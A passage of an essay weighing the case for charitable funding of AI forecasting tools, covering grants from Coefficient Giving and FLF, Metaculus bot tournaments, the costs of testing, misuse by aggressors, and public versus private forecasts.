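Much of the charitable money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026), a database entry, records a grant of $5.5 million to Metaculus in May 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed on 6 February 2026, offered $8 million to $10 million in total. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years.

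Less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for the AI transition. It gave no reason in either notice, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the earlier grants worked.

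The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) funds smaller, earlier-stage projects. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, building pilot tools that help people reason and coordinate. Forethought says its paper informed the programme. In June 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge about real cases. FLF estimated that anyone who won $50,000 would have a 75% chance of being offered further paid work.

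Commercial investors have more to spend. The forecasting start-up Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025, partly from the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu. Eight months later, Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The round would be at least five times what Coefficient Giving had planned to spend on its whole call for proposals.

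### How long a better scaffold stays ahead

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. (The points measure how much better a forecaster did than the rest of the field.) Leading models without elaborate scaffolds were improving by about 0.9 points a month. The middle of the range therefore gives

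8 / 0.9 ≈ 9 months

and the two ends give about six and twelve. Metaculus picked out the five bots after seeing the results, so some of their advantage was probably luck, and six months may be nearer the truth. Alexander gives the same figure in November 2026 for how far general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised forecasting systems. He expects the general models to match the best human forecasters by the end of the year.

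The lead shrinks if the models speed up. At twice the monthly gain, eight points would be worth only four and a half months.

A developer can move a scaffold to each new model, so the lead it provides can outlast any one model. Metaculus's single-prompt bots came first in early 2025 and second of 96 that spring, but their best finishes since then have been 14th of 134 and 18th of 173, although a version with better search came tenth in the autumn. Scaffolds have therefore become more valuable, at least for now. But they need continual adaptation, which a two-year grant that ends with a finished product won't fund.

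It is also doubtful that this work needs large grants. Hobbyists and students built seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, when outside entrants competed for $50,000 in total. In a survey after the previous tournament, development time was almost unrelated to a bot's score. Some top-ten bots took less than 40 hours, and others took more than four months of full-time work. Coefficient Giving's $8 million would have paid for 160 such prize pools, enough for more than 50 years at three tournaments a year.

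The hobbyists relied on models that companies had trained at enormous expense, and on questions that Metaculus staff had written and resolved. A charity can't match the companies' spending on training, but it can pay people to write and resolve questions.

### Work that a better model won't do

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI forecaster as good as today's best specialised system. In this example, with invented numbers, general models reach that level in six months and the ministry then needs 18 months to test, secure and buy one, so officials start using it in month 24. A grant that produced the specialised system today would let them start in month 18, while a grant that halved the time for testing, securing and buying would let them start in month 15 without any improvement in accuracy.

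Forethought suggests paying for better data, scaffolds and computing power, as well as interfaces, privacy technology, a trusted brand, and work to prepare institutions to adopt a tool. In its funding call, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for software that breaks vague concerns into answerable questions, tests of whether forecasts are relevant to decisions, and checks on whether a model's stated reasons determine its answers. It also warned that a good track record alone often fails to convince decision-makers.

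Charitable money looks most useful for testing these tools. Checking whether an adviser's 5% forecasts should really be 10% takes about 185 independent questions. The better bots in Metaculus's autumn survey cost about $1.40 a question to run, or around $260 for the full set. Having superforecasters answer the same questions for comparison would cost $555,000, assuming $3,000 per question. Few hobbyists could spend that much, but it is an ordinary amount for Coefficient Giving. The money would be more useful for questions about policy effects and AI progress, where there is little existing evidence, than for more questions about share prices.

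FLF's judges consider whether an entry will improve as AI does and whether other teams can build on it. More funders should use these criteria. A well-chosen set of test questions meets them because the same kind of test can be used on every later model, while a clever prompt for this year's model usually doesn't.

### If accuracy is valuable, won't someone buy it?

Traders earn money from better forecasts of inflation or interest rates, and prediction markets pay people for forecasting correctly. A charity that subsidises the same forecasts may only be saving investors money. This concern seems justified when the subsidy is for raw accuracy on questions that are soon settled.

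Prediction markets give traders less incentive to work on the questions leaders most need to ask. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked trader on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that prediction markets trade roughly $500 billion a year, but complains that much of this goes on basketball players' statistics and five-minute moves in bitcoin. No trader profits from showing that a hospital security programme would cut closures by five percentage points instead of 17, because the market could never settle the bet.

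Companies may still sell answers to such questions. Felicis' *Our Seed Investment in Sooth* describes a product that gives a probability with a chain of causes and lets the customer change an assumption. Felicis is leading the investment, so it has a stake in Sooth's success. Customers can't easily tell whether the revised probability is accurate, and sellers have little reason to pay for a test that their product might fail, so independent testing is likely to remain underfunded even if a lot of money goes into the products.

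### Foresight for aggressors

Better forecasts also help people with bad aims. Suppose a government will invade a neighbour only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Accurate advice would prevent a war if the government believes its chance is 80% when it is really 40%, but would cause one if it believes 40% when the chance is really 80%. Whether more accurate advice makes war more or less likely therefore depends on which mistakes aggressors tend to make and on whether their targets can see the danger too. A neighbour with an equally good forecaster might reinforce its border in time and bring the invader's chance below 60%.

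The objection is strongest against tools that only a few powerful buyers can afford. Forethought raises a similar worry about tools for coordination, some of which could help small cliques gain and keep power. A funder can reduce the danger by paying for forecasts of epidemics or accidents, which help defenders more than attackers, and by making the results widely available. Some danger would remain, because a system that is good at predicting how a government will respond to an outbreak will probably also be fairly good at predicting its response to a coup.

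### Could the grants speed up dangerous AI?

Training a model to forecast might also improve its general reasoning, and a benchmark gives companies a new target. Coefficient Giving considered these risks and judged its grants more likely to help than harm. It argued that the sums were fairly small, that the projects applied existing models rather than improving them, and that such work should make AI more transparent and better calibrated.

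The argument that these grants are too small to affect AI progress is convincing, but they might also be too small to make forecasting tools arrive sooner, unless they pay for something companies neglect. Independent tests and help for ministries meet that condition, but another general forecasting model probably doesn't.

A model that can predict which machine-learning experiments will succeed would save AI researchers a lot of time and computing power, so a funder worried about the speed of AI progress should leave questions about experiment results out of its training sets. The funder could still ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, since governments need those dates for planning.

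### A hundred million dollars and few visible results

Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, according to the essay that argues against funding it. The figure is rough. The essay's author added up grants from a funder's spreadsheets, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had not received the millions attributed to it. The author objects that the money went to platforms and tools, and that nobody can point to better decisions, while other charities can point to hens out of cages or lower rates of malaria. The American intelligence agencies' prediction market went unread, which suggests that accuracy alone would not have changed this.

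Two people with a stake in the question replied below the essay. The Swift Centre's representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. But he or she said the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, though most details were confidential. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream" he had for it.

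Donors can't count confidential successes, though these may be real. The clearest public example of forecasts influencing a decision is the institute's 2022 tournament, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks after participants predicted that most existing ones would soon be too easy for models. But Coefficient Giving was already committed to forecasting. Such users may be the natural place to start. Alexander thinks that, unlike politicians, people working on AI safety are easy to persuade, so good automated forecasts of AI progress could quickly influence grants.

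Defenders can also argue that the stakes justify the spending. If another pandemic would cost $10 trillion, as Shulman estimates for COVID-19, then spending $100 million breaks even if it lowers the expected damage by 0.001%. This is true, but vaccine factories or better ventilation could pass the same test, so it doesn't show that forecasting and advisory tools are a better use of the money. The essay rightly replies that donors who justify risky grants by the chance of a rare, large success have to stop when the successes don't come.

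A funder could run a cheap experiment to test whether AI forecasts change officials' decisions. It would pay for an office's forecasts on condition that officials write down their intended decision before seeing each forecast and again afterwards. If none of 50 decisions changed, forecasts would probably change fewer than 6% of that office's decisions, and the funder could stop paying for them there. If ten changed, the funder could check whether they had changed for good reasons.

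### Public forecasts and private advice

A donor also has to choose who will see the forecasts. Published forecasts can reach every ministry, journalist and opposition party, and critics can score their accuracy. Officials who never asked for forecasts may also see them through the chatbots they already use. Forethought hopes that AI systems with strong and trusted records could bring rival parties' expectations closer together, which requires both sides to see the same forecasts. An official who favours a particular policy will also find it harder to suppress an unwelcome forecast once others have read it.

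Some questions can't be asked publicly. A foreign minister who publicly asked whether a rival would accept a particular offer would reveal the offer. Private advice can also draw on secret files and arrive within the hour. But outsiders can't check it, so the public has to rely on claims like those made by the Swift Centre and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Charitable money seems better spent on public tests of AI forecasters than on private advice for ministries. Ministries already have budgets and a reason to buy private advice, but no single ministry gains enough from a public test to pay for one that everybody can use. A charity could pay to score a fixed version of an AI forecaster on several hundred open questions, and a ministry could run the same version on its own secure computers. The public score would not cover answers based on secret files, so the ministry would still have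 to keep its own record of those answers.
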